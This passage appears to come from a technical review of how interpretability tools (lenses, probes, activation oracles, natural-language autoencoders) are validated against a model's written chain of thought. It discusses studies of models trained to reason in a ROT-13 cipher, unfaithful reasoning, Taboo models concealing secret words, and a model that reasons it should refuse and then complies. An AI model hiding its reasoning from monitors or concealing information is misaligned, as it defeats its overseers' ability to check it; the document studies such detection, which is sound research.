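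### A tuned lens checked against a known answer

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, prompted six open models with long sequences of letters from hidden Markov models, which are random processes with an unseen state that changes over time and affects which letter comes next. The researchers knew the rules of each process, so they could calculate the correct probabilities for every next letter. This gave them a reference that didn't depend on the language model or another lens.

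Balcells and colleagues trained some tuned lenses to produce these correct probabilities. At most layers, the lenses' readouts were closer to the correct probabilities than the model's final output was. Lenses trained on shuffled or random targets did much worse, so the flexibility of a large learned matrix doesn't explain the result. But as they acknowledge, a lens trained on correct probabilities may find information that the model never uses.

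They therefore trained tuned lenses in the standard way too, on the model's output alone. In early to middle layers, these readouts were also closer to the truth than the final output. Balcells and colleagues suggest that later layers move the prediction away from the truth, perhaps because patterns learned from ordinary text have more influence there. Another possible explanation is that the lens can't reproduce the output exactly and leaves out some of its errors.

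On either explanation, someone who scored these lenses against the model's output would have counted an improvement as an error. The same could happen with written reasoning, because the model picks each word from the same output distribution.

### Reasoning in a cipher

In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) used the text as a reference without the built-in agreement. They trained a model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so "California" becomes "Pnyvsbeavn".

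The researchers collected responses to ordinary chat prompts from a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They converted the reasoning into ROT-13, left the final answers in English, and fine-tuned the model on about 85,500 of these examples. Fine-tuning was necessary because none of the open models they tried could reason coherently in ROT-13 when asked to.

The test used 50 two-hop questions, including the Ride question. Each asks for the capital of the state where a famous person was born or died. The model answered 72% correctly. Its decrypted reasoning contained the expected person's name in 73.5% of cases and the expected state in 83.7%, allowing for small spelling mistakes.

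The answer key contains some errors. It lists Oregon as the birthplace of novelist Ken Kesey, who was born in Colorado, and New York as the birthplace of physician Elizabeth Blackwell, who was born in England. These errors affect the model's scores but not the lens's, because Fang and Marks scored the lens against whatever the model wrote.

At each word of the reasoning, the researchers checked whether the logit lens returned the English translation of the cipher word the model was completing. Accuracy was highest in the later-middle layers, peaking around layer 58 of 80.

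The cipher removes both kinds of trivial agreement. At the last layer, the lens has to return pieces of "Pnyvsbeavn" because the model is about to write it, and a lens that copies its input also returns pieces of cipher. Neither would match "California", so an English match has to come from something the model represents between its input and its output. Fang and Marks also left the output layer unchanged during fine-tuning, so the lens still used the links between hidden states and English words that the model had before it learned the cipher.

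A tuned lens trained on the cipher model would probably do worse here, because its training would reward producing cipher. One trained on the original model might still work, since *Eliciting Latent Predictions* found that tuned lenses usually transfer well from a base model to its fine-tuned versions.

The experiment is good evidence that the logit lens can recover the meaning of text from hidden states when neither the input nor the output states it plainly. But it isn't evidence that the lens recovers the computation behind the text, because the model probably has to represent "California" and then encode it to write "Pnyvsbeavn", whether or not it used California to find Sacramento. Fang and Marks didn't test whether changing the decoded words would change the answer.

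### Turning the readouts into a transcript

Fang and Marks also tried to reconstruct whole passages of reasoning. They listed the lens's top word at every token and dropped repeated words. A small language model, Llama-8B, turned the list into readable English, and a larger one, Llama-70B, graded its similarity to the decrypted reasoning from 0 to 10.

The grader scored two baselines. One was a pair of transcripts from two randomly chosen questions, which shows how much similarity comes from all the questions having the same form. The other was the raw cipher text.

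Transcripts from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging the lens over layers 54 to 62 barely helped, but keeping only the lens's high-confidence words improved scores significantly.

Fang and Marks call this pipeline fully unsupervised because no step uses the cipher's key. However, they chose layer 58 because it had scored best against the decrypted text on the same questions. Someone facing an unknown cipher would need another way to choose a layer, such as picking the one with the most readable output.

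The small language model may also have contributed facts of its own. If it received "capital", "state" and "Roosevelt", it could add "New York" and "Albany" without getting either from the hidden states. A third baseline, in which the small model writes the reasoning from the question alone, would show how large this effect is.

The transcripts also contain words that the model didn't write. When asked about the president in 1905, the model listed Theodore Roosevelt and William Howard Taft as presidents of the early 1900s. The layer-60 readouts for the same passage include "McKin" and "Wood", which look like the beginnings of McKinley and Woodrow Wilson, two other presidents of that period. The lens may have picked up other names the model could have written next, but a grader that compares the transcript with the text has to treat these names as noise.

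In an appendix, Fang and Marks tested a simple probe on the same model. For each person or state, they recorded the hidden state at the end of the plain English name, such as "Sally Ride", and subtracted the hidden states for random words. They then compared the resulting vector with the hidden states in the cipher reasoning. Similarity peaked where the model was writing about that person or state. Shared spelling can't explain this, because the probe came from English and the reasoning was in cipher.

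The probes worked best around layer 20 and declined only slowly after that, while the logit lens was still producing mostly junk at layer 40. The concepts were therefore probably present at layer 40 in a form the lens couldn't decode. A low lens score at a layer is poor evidence that the hidden state lacks the content.

Fang and Marks caution that their results may not generalize far. They trained the model on translations of its own English reasoning, using low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts how the weights can change. The easiest thing for the model to learn may have been to keep thinking in English and translate at the end. They expect that if a model ever developed a code by itself, it would probably do so during reinforcement learning. Such a code, and the hidden states behind it, might not map neatly onto English.

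### Models that reason in hidden vectors

Some experimental models do their intermediate reasoning without writing anything. There is no text to copy, but also none to use as a reference, so researchers check lenses against steps they know from the problem itself.

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied Huginn-3.5B, which passes its hidden state through the same four blocks of layers many times before it produces a token. The paper compared the logit lens with a "coda lens", which first runs the hidden state through the model's last two blocks. The two lenses often gave completely different readouts of the same hidden state. On arithmetic questions, the logit lens returned words like "unity" and "friendships" after the fourth block, while the coda lens returned digits. After the first block, the logit lens returned mostly digits and the coda lens returned words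 like "answer" and "clarification".

A disagreement this large shows that at least one of the lenses is unsuitable for that layer. A researcher who tried only the logit lens after the fourth block might have concluded that the hidden state contained no numbers. Agreement between related lenses, however, is only weak evidence that they are accurate.

Lu and colleagues then looked for intermediate results at the blocks where each lens worked best. If the model calculates 2 × 3 + 1 step by step, for instance, 6 should become readable before 7. On 67 questions that the model answered correctly, the ranks of the intermediate and final answers improved quickly and together, with the final answer mostly ahead. The order briefly reversed around the sixth pass, and they don't explain why.

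The baseline was the rank of the word "the", which is too easy to beat because almost any digit should outrank "the" on an arithmetic question. Other digits would have been a better comparison. Still, the lenses may have shown little step-by-step reasoning because there was little to find. On grade-school math problems, increasing the number of passes from 4 to 32 raised the model's accuracy only from 3.1% to 4.9%, but it reached at least 24.9% when it could write out its reasoning.

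Lenses have done better on models trained with Coconut or CODI, which replace written reasoning steps with a short series of hidden vectors. Each vector is the final hidden state at one position, which the model takes as its next input instead of a word. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) first checked whether the models needed these vectors. On two logic benchmarks, the models nearly always gave the same answer without them, so the researchers looked for reasoning steps only in math problems, where the vectors mattered.

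In one problem, Carmen completes 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. At successive points in the hidden reasoning, the logit lens's top-ranked words were 30 and 40, the two subtotals, and then 70, the answer. To test this at scale, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the ten highest-ranked words at each vector for the steps of a known correct solution. They required each number used in a step to appear either before the step's result or in the question.

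They found a complete solution for 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model, and for 24% to 36% of incorrectly answered ones. As a control, they searched for five solutions to other problems with the same number of steps, and found at least one of the five only 2% to 8% of the time. The lists of ten words therefore rarely matched a solution by chance.

The high rates depend partly on accepting numbers from the question. Without these, the best model's rate fell from 93% to 65%, and the other three models' rates fell to between 8% and 17%. Those three models mostly encoded the results of steps but not the numbers that went into them.

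Coconut and CODI learn from correct written solutions, and CODI is explicitly trained to match its hidden states just before the answer to those of a version that writes its steps out. Training may therefore have made the hidden vectors resemble written steps, which would make checking them against text circular. Dilgren and Wiegreffe raise this possibility themselves, and warn that lenses may fail on models that learn hidden reasoning with less guidance from language.

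Their second test doesn't need a known solution. They guess which calculation a vector represents, change one number in the question, and check whether the readout changes to the new result. For example, if Carmen completes 6 crosswords instead of 3, a vector whose readout was 30 should now give 60. For the best model, in 93% of correctly answered problems, they found a full set of steps that each passed at least one of three such checks. In 67%, they found a set in which every step passed all three. This shows that the readouts respond to changes in the question as the proposed steps would, which a match with a fixed text can't show. As they acknowledge, it doesn't prove that the model uses those steps to reach its answer.

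A lens also shouldn't necessarily find a number at every vector. *Scratchpad Thinking*, another study of CODI, found that even-numbered steps store numbers while odd-numbered steps carry out the operations.

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) tested the link between readouts and answers more directly. They trained a small CODI model on chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the previous result by a new number, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by 50. With the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. The next step gives 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which leaves a remainder of 16 as the answer.

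On these two-step problems, the logit lens could read the intermediate result at all six hidden vectors, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. Liang and Pan then changed the second input and copied hidden states from the original run back in, one position at a time. Copying in the state just before the first vector, or at either of the first two vectors, could restore the original answer in roughly 70% to 100% of cases. Copying in a later vector alone never did, even though the lens had read its content correctly.

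With four or more steps, the lens and separate probes could reliably find only the last one or two intermediate results. The tools may still be working correctly, because the model doesn't always need the earlier results. For instance, if the next input is 10, the previous results 3, 8 and 13 all lead to 31, so the model can discard most of the information about which one it had.

Liang and Pan removed such shortcuts by replacing 50 with a prime number, so that different previous results always lead to different next ones unless the input is zero. The model's accuracy dropped, and the intermediate results became hard or impossible to read. Even a correct list of steps is therefore an unreliable reference for a lens, because the model may skip steps or fail to carry them out.

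## Probes and decoders trained on reasoning text

Unlike lenses, probes and oracles can be trained on written reasoning, and a single chain of thought may supply hundreds of training examples. But a tool trained this way can score well by learning the wording of the text or the habits of the labeler.

### From a written step to a trained probe

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* applies the basic procedure to three tasks. In one, a model receives a string of brackets and must choose the closing bracket that comes next. The written reasoning goes through the string in steps such as "Seen '{', stack depth is 2", where stack depth is the number of brackets still open.

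The researchers find each step by pattern matching, extract its label and pair the label with the hidden state at the step's last token. At every layer, they fit a logistic regression, which learns how much weight to give each number in the hidden state. They train it on 80% of the pairs and test it on the rest. For a set of logic puzzles, the label is whether the final conclusion is true or false, and for grade-school math, it is the arithmetic operation in the step.

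| Label | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack depth | 74.9% | 81.1% | 82.0% |
| Truth value | 91.8% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Arithmetic operation | 71.2% | 81.8% | 74.2% |

Gemma got none of the bracket problems right, although a probe trained to read bracket depth from its hidden states was 82% accurate. The paper concludes that the model represented the structure of the task but didn't use it to answer. But the text had just stated the depth, so the probe could find it in the hidden state even if the model hadn't worked anything out. If anything, it's surprising that the probe didn't score higher. A model that represents the depth correctly could also still answer wrongly, because it has to identify which type of bracket to close.

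### When the probe learns the wording

The main safeguard here is a text-only baseline. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognize eight kinds of reasoning step, such as recalling a formula, making a deduction or doing arithmetic. On Qwen3-8B, the probes reached an AUC of 0.937. The better of two classifiers based on the word counts in each step reached 0.849, and one given only the step's position in the reasoning reached 0.718. On two other models, the probes' AUC was 0.041 and 0.097 higher than that of the word-count classifiers.

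This comparison favors the probes, because a hidden state can carry information from all the preceding text, while the word counters used only the step itself. A language model given all the text up to that point would be a fairer baseline. It might do extremely well, since GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text. No probe could beat GPT-5 itself on this test, because GPT-5 would score 100% against its own labels. A good probe score can still show that the hidden state represents these categories in a form that a simple classifier can detect.

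Researchers can also test a probe on text with misleading wording. Jeong and colleagues tested theirs on only the steps containing vocabulary typical of a different kind of step, and the AUC on Qwen3-8B was still 0.919. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to predict which capabilities a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the disguised aspect 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for two text classifiers.

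Researchers could do the same for arithmetic. If Tom has 8 apples, 3 more than Ann, finding Ann's total takes subtraction, though the word "more" suggests addition. A probe that had learned only the wording would get such steps wrong.

### When the labels are wrong

Pattern matching works well on steps with a fixed format, but labeling ordinary reasoning takes judgment. Jeong and colleagues checked GPT-5's labels on a sample of 84 steps by having three people from a group of seven label each step. At least two of the three agreed on 81 steps, and GPT-5 gave the majority's label on 64 of these, or 76% of the full sample. All three people agreed on only 50 steps, so some of GPT-5's apparent errors may come from vague categories.

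Labeling errors, like errors in the reasoning itself, do the most harm when they are systematic. If the labeler calls every deduction that contains numbers "arithmetic", the probe will learn to do the same, and this will raise its test score because the test labels contain the same error.

The remedy is to score the probe on hand-labeled steps. This takes more than 84 steps, because a 76% score on a sample that small has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

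Human labels don't solve the problem of unfaithful reasoning, because people read the same text. Jeong and colleagues accept this and describe their labels as approximations of what the text expresses. Their probes also identified the kind of step almost as well when the step contained a factual error (an AUC of 0.955, compared with 0.971). A probe can therefore detect that a model is doing arithmetic even when the arithmetic is wrong.

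### When training examples leak into the test

Hidden states from the same chain of thought share many details of the problem, such as its names, numbers and topic. If researchers split the states into training and test sets at random, a probe can do well by recognizing the problem. Mehrafarin and Konstas had an average of 185 hidden states per question for Llama 3.1 8B, so with a random split, almost every test state would have had neighbors in the training set. They instead divided the questions into five groups and tested each group with a probe trained on the other four.

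The logic puzzles in *Mechanistic Evidence* would be particularly vulnerable to leakage. Every step of a puzzle has the same label, the truth value of the final conclusion. A probe whose training data included one step could therefore label the others correctly just by identifying the puzzle.

The paper doesn't report whether it kept each puzzle's steps together. Its probes scored between 91.7% and 91.8% on all three models, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the scores measured how well each model represents truth. Something in the data, such as leakage or an uneven mix of true and false answers, is a more likely explanation.

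Leakage between training and test data doesn't always affect results much. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) trained probes to predict how Gemma 2 9B would respond to a change in its written reasoning. Allowing examples from the same question in both the training and test sets changed the results by at most two percentage points. But the study had fewer than three labeled examples per question on average, so few training examples shared a question with any given test example.

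Keeping the training and test questions separate may not be enough. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, probes identified the secret words of Taboo models almost perfectly, even when the models were writing about something unrelated. However, the training and test sets contained hidden states from the same fine-tuned models, so the probes may have recognized the model without detecting the word, as the paper acknowledges. There were four models for each word, so the researchers could have trained the probes on three and tested them on the fourth.

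A control task can measure how well a probe could perform using only a suspected shortcut. Researchers keep the hidden states but replace the labels with new ones that the probe can predict only by using the shortcut. To test for position, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled labels and also gave all states at the same position the same random label. Control probes for Llama reached an average AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.84 for the real probes.

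The difference, 0.22, is called selectivity. On a causal judgment task with Qwen 2.5 7B, selectivity was slightly negative, so the result gave no evidence that the real probe had found anything more useful than position.

### Labels from the model's final response

The reasoning text can also supply a probe's input, with the labels taken from what the model does next. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, gave open reasoning models harmful requests, such as how to smuggle drugs. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model respond from there. An automated judge labeled each response safe or unsafe. For requests it hadn't seen in training, the probe had to predict this label from the hidden state at the last token before the cut.

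For s1.1, a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's F1 for safe responses was between 69 and 74 (out of 100) on three sets of requests. The best text monitor on each set scored between 52 and 65. In a smaller test with 60 examples, the probe also beat GPT-4.1 and seven computer science graduate students. The students who had studied 100 labeled examples did slightly worse than those who hadn't. Chan and colleagues suggest that the examples led these students to rely on irrelevant cues, such as the length of the reasoning.

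The probe's advantage was less consistent on two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It still had the higher F1, but F1 depends on the threshold a classifier uses to call a response safe. On a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, the best text classifier was slightly ahead on one model (53.2 to 52.7) and clearly ahead on the other (61.1 to 54.2). The text classifiers were off-the-shelf detectors of harmful content that hadn't been trained to predict a response from the reasoning before it, so part of the probe's lead on F1 may come from a better threshold.

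Labels taken from the final response avoid part of the circularity because they don't assume that the reasoning is faithful. In one example, the model writes that the request is illegal and that it shouldn't help, and then helps anyway. A probe that had learned only to detect such remarks would get this case wrong. The comparison between the probe and the text monitors is also fair, since neither supplied the labels.

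However, a correct prediction of "unsafe" doesn't show whether the model reached that response by the steps it wrote, so this kind of label can't validate a readout such as "California". The labels also depend on a judge that reads text and can make mistakes.

Chan and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is often unfaithful, but the text monitors may have failed simply because the model hadn't yet settled on a response and its reasoning accurately reflected that. This would fit the students' report that the reasoning rarely gave a definite sign of what the response would be.

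### Training an oracle on split reasoning

An oracle can use much richer labels than a probe because it answers in sentences. In the recipe of Karvonen and colleagues, it receives a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" Each of the first three question marks is a placeholder for one hidden state from the model under study. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add that hidden state, v, to the oracle's own hidden state at the placeholder, h:

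h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Dividing v by its length and multiplying by the length of h gives it the same length as h, so a hidden state from a layer with large values doesn't overwhelm the oracle. Because the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study, it can probably use the added vectors more easily.

Training then adjusts the oracle to give the right answers. Many of the original questions were about details of a system prompt, such as the required tone. Bauer and colleagues argue that hidden states often don't contain these details in an accessible form. If so, training teaches the oracle to guess or give vague answers. The questions also had little to do with the model's own reasoning.

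Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the replacement questions about split chains of thought. The oracle receives hidden states from the first part (the prefix) and has to answer a question about the second (the suffix). On the Ride question, Sonnet might split the text after "The first American woman in space was Sally Ride." Asking which U.S. state comes next would be a poor training question, because anyone who knows where Ride was born could answer it from the prefix text. It would be better to ask whether the model will go back and doubt that Ride was the first, if the hidden states contain some sign of uncertainty.

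Bauer and colleagues measured the results on AObench, their own set of eleven tests, with scores adjusted so that guessing gets zero. All their changes together raised the score from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310, accounting for about a third of the total gain.

The other changes were simpler. Text the model had written replaced web pages, the oracle received hidden states from five adjacent layers (about 60% to 70% of the way through the model), and the added vectors were twice as strong. The effect of the model-written text alone is hard to measure because the new questions also came from such text.

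A newer training method, from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), relies much less on written reasoning. The oracle's training was 5% predicting the next step of a chain of thought, 37.5% answering questions about the model's user, 37.5% predicting web text, and 20% predicting ordinary responses.

### Scoring the oracle

In some AObench tests, the oracle has to give information that a researcher can check, such as a number in an equation or the answer the model would give if interrupted. In others, a language model judges whether the oracle's description of the reasoning is specific and free of made-up details.

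The full recipe raised the score for avoiding hallucinations from 68.8% to 84.6%. This score averages four tests, including one on naming the general subject of a problem, so it isn't the share of answers without hallucinations. Hallucinations became more common at first, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to the new questions teaching the oracle to make more specific claims, which are easier to prove wrong than vague ones. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low.

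How researchers score the tests can change the results a great deal. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle output "no" for almost every question and was right 50% of the time, which looks like guessing. But it gave "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct than when it wasn't, and its AUC was 0.83. Bauer and colleagues therefore recommend AUC over accuracy for yes-or-no questions.

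The original oracle's score also depends on how many hidden states it receives. When asked why a model was about to backtrack, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last hidden state and 2.10 with the last fifty. With about twenty, it matched Qwen3-8B answering the same question from the full text. A researcher who gave it only one hidden state would have concluded that reading the text was better.

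Asking the oracle the same question several times can catch some hallucinations. In the Taboo test, its individual answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only answers that at least eight out of ten attempts agreed on, 19.4% of the items remained, and 94.3% of those answers were correct. Repeated sampling can't catch an error that the oracle makes every time, though, and training on mislabeled text would produce such errors.

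They also warn that automated judges are unreliable on open-ended answers and that small changes in a prompt can shift the scores. When they trained an oracle specifically on a set of narrow reasoning tasks, it could match a linear probe but never clearly beat it. For a yes-or-no question with plenty of labeled examples, the probe is the better choice because it takes less compute and can't output made-up details.

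### Reading the state or guessing the suffix

An oracle may predict the suffix correctly by reading a plan from the hidden state, or by inferring what the prefix was about and guessing the rest. The instructions to Sonnet were meant to prevent such guessing, but a question that Sonnet judges hard to answer from the prefix may still be easy for a model trained on thousands of similar ones.

Bauer and colleagues trained a text-only version of their oracle on the same objective. It saw all the text up to the relevant point but no hidden states, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this comparison early in the project and don't consider it strong evidence, but it is still a reason to doubt that the gains on AObench come from better reading of hidden states.

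But even a perfect tie wouldn't prove that the oracle ignores its input. The text-only version was a copy of the model that produced the hidden states, so it could compute much the same states from the text. A tie would mean that the oracle offers no advantage for monitoring a model whose text we can read. We could still use the oracle to ask whether a particular hidden state contains a piece of information, which the text-only version can't tell us.

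AObench includes a more direct test. It gives the oracle hidden states from identical tokens that followed different passages and checks whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully. An oracle that recovers only the tokens would fail. Bauer and colleagues report a significant improvement on this test. However, someone who had read the earlier passages would also pass, so passing doesn't show that the oracle found a plan.

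The prefix's hidden states can also reveal only a limited amount about the suffix. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes to predict upcoming tokens in general text. At eight tokens ahead, the probes were not clearly better than a baseline based only on word frequency. A language model can probably extract more than a linear probe, and the general direction of an argument is easier to predict than its exact words. Still, the prefix's hidden states may not contain the answer to a question about a detail fifty tokens into the suffix.

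Randomness adds to this problem because models usually choose each token partly by chance, so the same prefix can lead to different suffixes. The hidden states at the split are the same in every case and can't contain the results of later random choices. If the training data has only one suffix per prefix, some labels depend on chance, and the oracle learns to give the most common answer for similar prefixes.

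Researchers could reduce both problems by generating, say, twenty suffixes for each prefix. Suppose two prefixes sound equally confident, but the model backtracks in 18 of the 20 suffixes after one and in only 2 after the other. If the oracle can tell such pairs apart and a text-only reader with the same training can't, the oracle is probably using information in the hidden states that is hard to get from the text.

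### Blind spots from training

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* found that training an oracle on a particular model's hidden states made it worse at reading that model. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo, each with one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon". They then trained a separate oracle on each copy's hidden states, and another on the original model's, using the same questions for all.

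The table shows how often the oracles named the secret word of models that had been fine-tuned only on Taboo and gave helpful hints.

| Oracle trained on hidden states from | Secret word named |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A Taboo model with a different word | 71% |
| A Taboo model with the same word | 35% |

The drop from 94% to 71% suggests that training on any Taboo model hurt performance somewhat, but an oracle did much worse on its own training word. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secret words, the oracle trained on "leaf" tended to miss "leaf" and find "moon", and the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse. On models that had learned to refuse requests for the word, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller.

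The information seems to have reached the oracle, since probes could identify the secret word from the oracle's own hidden states far more often than chance. An intervention gives better evidence because it doesn't depend on another trained tool. When the researchers removed the fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 of the oracle, the oracle gave the secret word a higher probability again.

The paper doesn't establish exactly how the blind spot forms. One plausible explanation is that the hidden states contained traces of the secret word throughout training, but the training questions were about other things. The oracle could then have learned to ignore those traces.

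If that is right, training on written reasoning carries a similar risk. Training an oracle on questions about the suffix rewards it for reporting what the model goes on to write. If hidden states regularly contain something the model never writes, this training does not reward the oracle for reporting it and might teach the oracle to ignore it. Researchers could check for this by planting a known concept in a model and comparing the oracle before and after it trains on that model's hidden states.

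## Decoders that reconstruct or invent the text

The third premise, that a readout gets its content from the hidden state, is hardest to defend for decoders that write sentences, because these decoders are language models themselves. On the Ride question, an oracle or an NLA could return "California" without finding it in the hidden state:

- By text inversion, it could answer from the recovered wording of the question.
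- From its own knowledge, it could add Ride's home state after recovering nothing more than her name.
- By confabulation, it could recover the rough topic and the answer, "Sacramento", and make up a middle step that connects them.

In each case, the readout would match the written reasoning perfectly.

### Recovering the question

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tests whether text inversion could explain a decoder's good scores. It evaluates two decoders on questions about six kinds of simple fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Patchscopes needs no training and reads a single hidden state. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about all the hidden states at one layer.

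With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT answered 64% of the questions correctly and Patchscopes 38%. A copy of Llama that received only the text also answered 64% correctly. With Ministral 8B, the text-only copy did best, at 68%.

The researchers then built a decoder that could work only by inversion. They trained a model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its hidden states at layer 15, then gave the rebuilt text and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama. The two together also averaged 64%. They did better than LIT on the origins of foods (59% versus 45%) but worse on athletes' sports (76% versus 84%).

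LIT could get its score by inversion alone, but the result doesn't prove that it works this way. A decoder that reads only one hidden state has less text to recover. Reconstructions from a single state were much less accurate.

### Knowledge that belongs to the decoder

To separate a decoder's knowledge from the model's, the same researchers invented people and gave each one a country and a favorite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They fine-tuned a model on biographies of these people but didn't show the biographies to the decoder.

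The attributes originally fit the names, so a person with a name typical of a country usually came from there. LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new model on the shuffled data, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. The decoders' answers about the new model fit the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the model had learned, so the decoders were probably guessing from the names.

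In another version, the researchers made up the attributes as well, and both decoders got every answer wrong. This result is limited evidence because the decoders would have had to produce words they had never seen. The researchers therefore trained a decoder on the invented facts too, with 200 people and at most ten options per attribute. The table shows average accuracy over the six attributes.

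| Which model had learned the invented facts | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model under study | 0% | 0% |
| Both the model and the decoder | 24% | 35% |
| Only the decoder | 27% | 37% |

When only the decoder had learned the facts, the hidden states couldn't contain them, yet the decoders were slightly more accurate than when both models had learned them. Some of the correct answers must be due to chance, since a random pick from ten options is right 10% of the time. A linear probe also averaged only 25% accuracy when the model under study had learned the facts, so its hidden states may not have held them in an accessible form. Even so, the decoders plainly output facts that the model under study hadn't learned.

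A simpler control is to run the decoder with no hidden states. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tried this with an oracle for Qwen3 on three topics that Chinese models censor: Falun Gong, the Tiananmen Square protests and the detention of Uyghurs. The oracle detected censorship in five of nine trials with hidden states and in seven of nine without them. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read the conversation detected it in five.

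The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it has already learned the censored facts. Asking whether the model is hiding information about organ harvesting, for example, also gives away the topic. The researchers suspect that training Qwen as an oracle weakens its censorship. Nine trials are too few to show that hidden states made the oracle worse, but without the control, one might have credited its five successes to the hidden states.

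An oracle may behave oddly when its input is missing, so researchers could also give it hidden states from an unrelated prompt. If its answers still match the written reasoning just as often, the matches aren't evidence that it is reading the hidden states.

### The same words after different reasoning

Like AObench, *Current activation oracles are hard to use* includes a test that keeps the words at the tested position the same and changes the text before them. Qwen3 32B received two versions of each of 25 puzzles, one complete and one missing information needed to solve it. For example, the complete version of one puzzle gave a swimming pool's length and width, while the incomplete version gave only its floor area.

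The researchers took 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from the reasoning on the complete puzzles and inserted them into the reasoning on the incomplete ones. They gave the oracle the hidden states at these phrases and asked whether the model was missing information. Its answer was yes for 59% of the phrases in their original context and 57% in the new one, and the answer was the same for 53 of the 54. It never correctly identified what was missing.

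The oracle's answer was yes 78% of the time for natural reasoning on the incomplete puzzles, where the model's confusion was visible in its words, so its answers seem to have depended mostly on the wording. However, the researchers didn't train a probe to check whether the hidden states at the neutral phrases contained any sign of the missing information.

At 2,300 points in the model's reasoning, they also asked the oracle why the model was about to backtrack. About 230 answers were correct and specific, and about 100 of those were for cases that a text-only reader could not answer.

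They then edited the earlier reasoning in 15 cases so that the model would backtrack for a different reason, without changing the words at the tested position. The oracle's answer changed correctly in eight cases, but each time it repeated something written just before that position. In one case, the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. The researchers replaced an algebraic check with a check of the last digit, and the oracle's answer changed from algebraic identities to the last digit, which the edited text had just mentioned as the "units digit".

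Anyone who scored the oracle against the written reasoning would have counted all eight as successes, even though the readouts may have come from that same text.

Vague answers can inflate a score too. In a set of 77 tests, a language model judged 49.4% of the oracle's answers to be generic. An answer such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations" fits almost any math problem, so a lenient grader would often find a match. More specific answers were sometimes absurd. On a problem about arranging plates, the oracle reported that the model was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA".

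The oracle did badly when there was no written reasoning to recover. When asked to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, it kept returning 10 or 12, although the true answers included −8,369 and 2,408. The researchers didn't check whether the right number ranked high among its other candidates.

One success is hard to explain by inversion. When the researchers added a weak "pirate" vector to the model's hidden states, the model's text looked normal, and a language model given the text detected nothing unusual. The oracle's answer still mentioned the sea and a mood for adventure. Neither the text nor the question could have supplied those details, so they must have come from the hidden states. But an artificial vector added throughout a response may be much easier to detect than one of the model's own intermediate steps.

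### What NLA training rewards

NLAs don't receive a question, so they can't take a cue from one. Their weakness is in the training objective. Training tries to minimize the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between a hidden state h and its reconstruction ĥ. Researchers report how well this worked as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

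Here h̄ is the average hidden state. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average. The NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage of training, which used summaries written by Claude, and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

The reconstructor learns by regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to a smaller error. A penalty keeps the descriptions close in style to the summaries.

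This process does not check individual sentences. On the Ride question, the false sentence "The text mentions Neil Armstrong" could reduce the error by giving the reconstructor evidence that the topic is American spaceflight. A true sentence about how the model arrived at California would not reduce the error if the reconstructor would produce the same ĥ without it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted one claim at a time from the descriptions and measured the change in reconstruction error. Deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the passage increased it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. The pattern was noisy in individual descriptions, so they call the reconstructor only a weak check on single claims. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though reconstruction improved.

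They recommend reading descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighboring tokens, because such claims were true more often. This works less well against text inversion, because neighboring tokens share most of their preceding text and a verbalizer could make the same inference from it each time.

An NLA's descriptions are under 500 tokens, shorter than the training passages, so it can't copy out a long passage. It does sometimes quote sentences word for word, and a short math problem would easily fit in a description.

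### Math problems solved without writing

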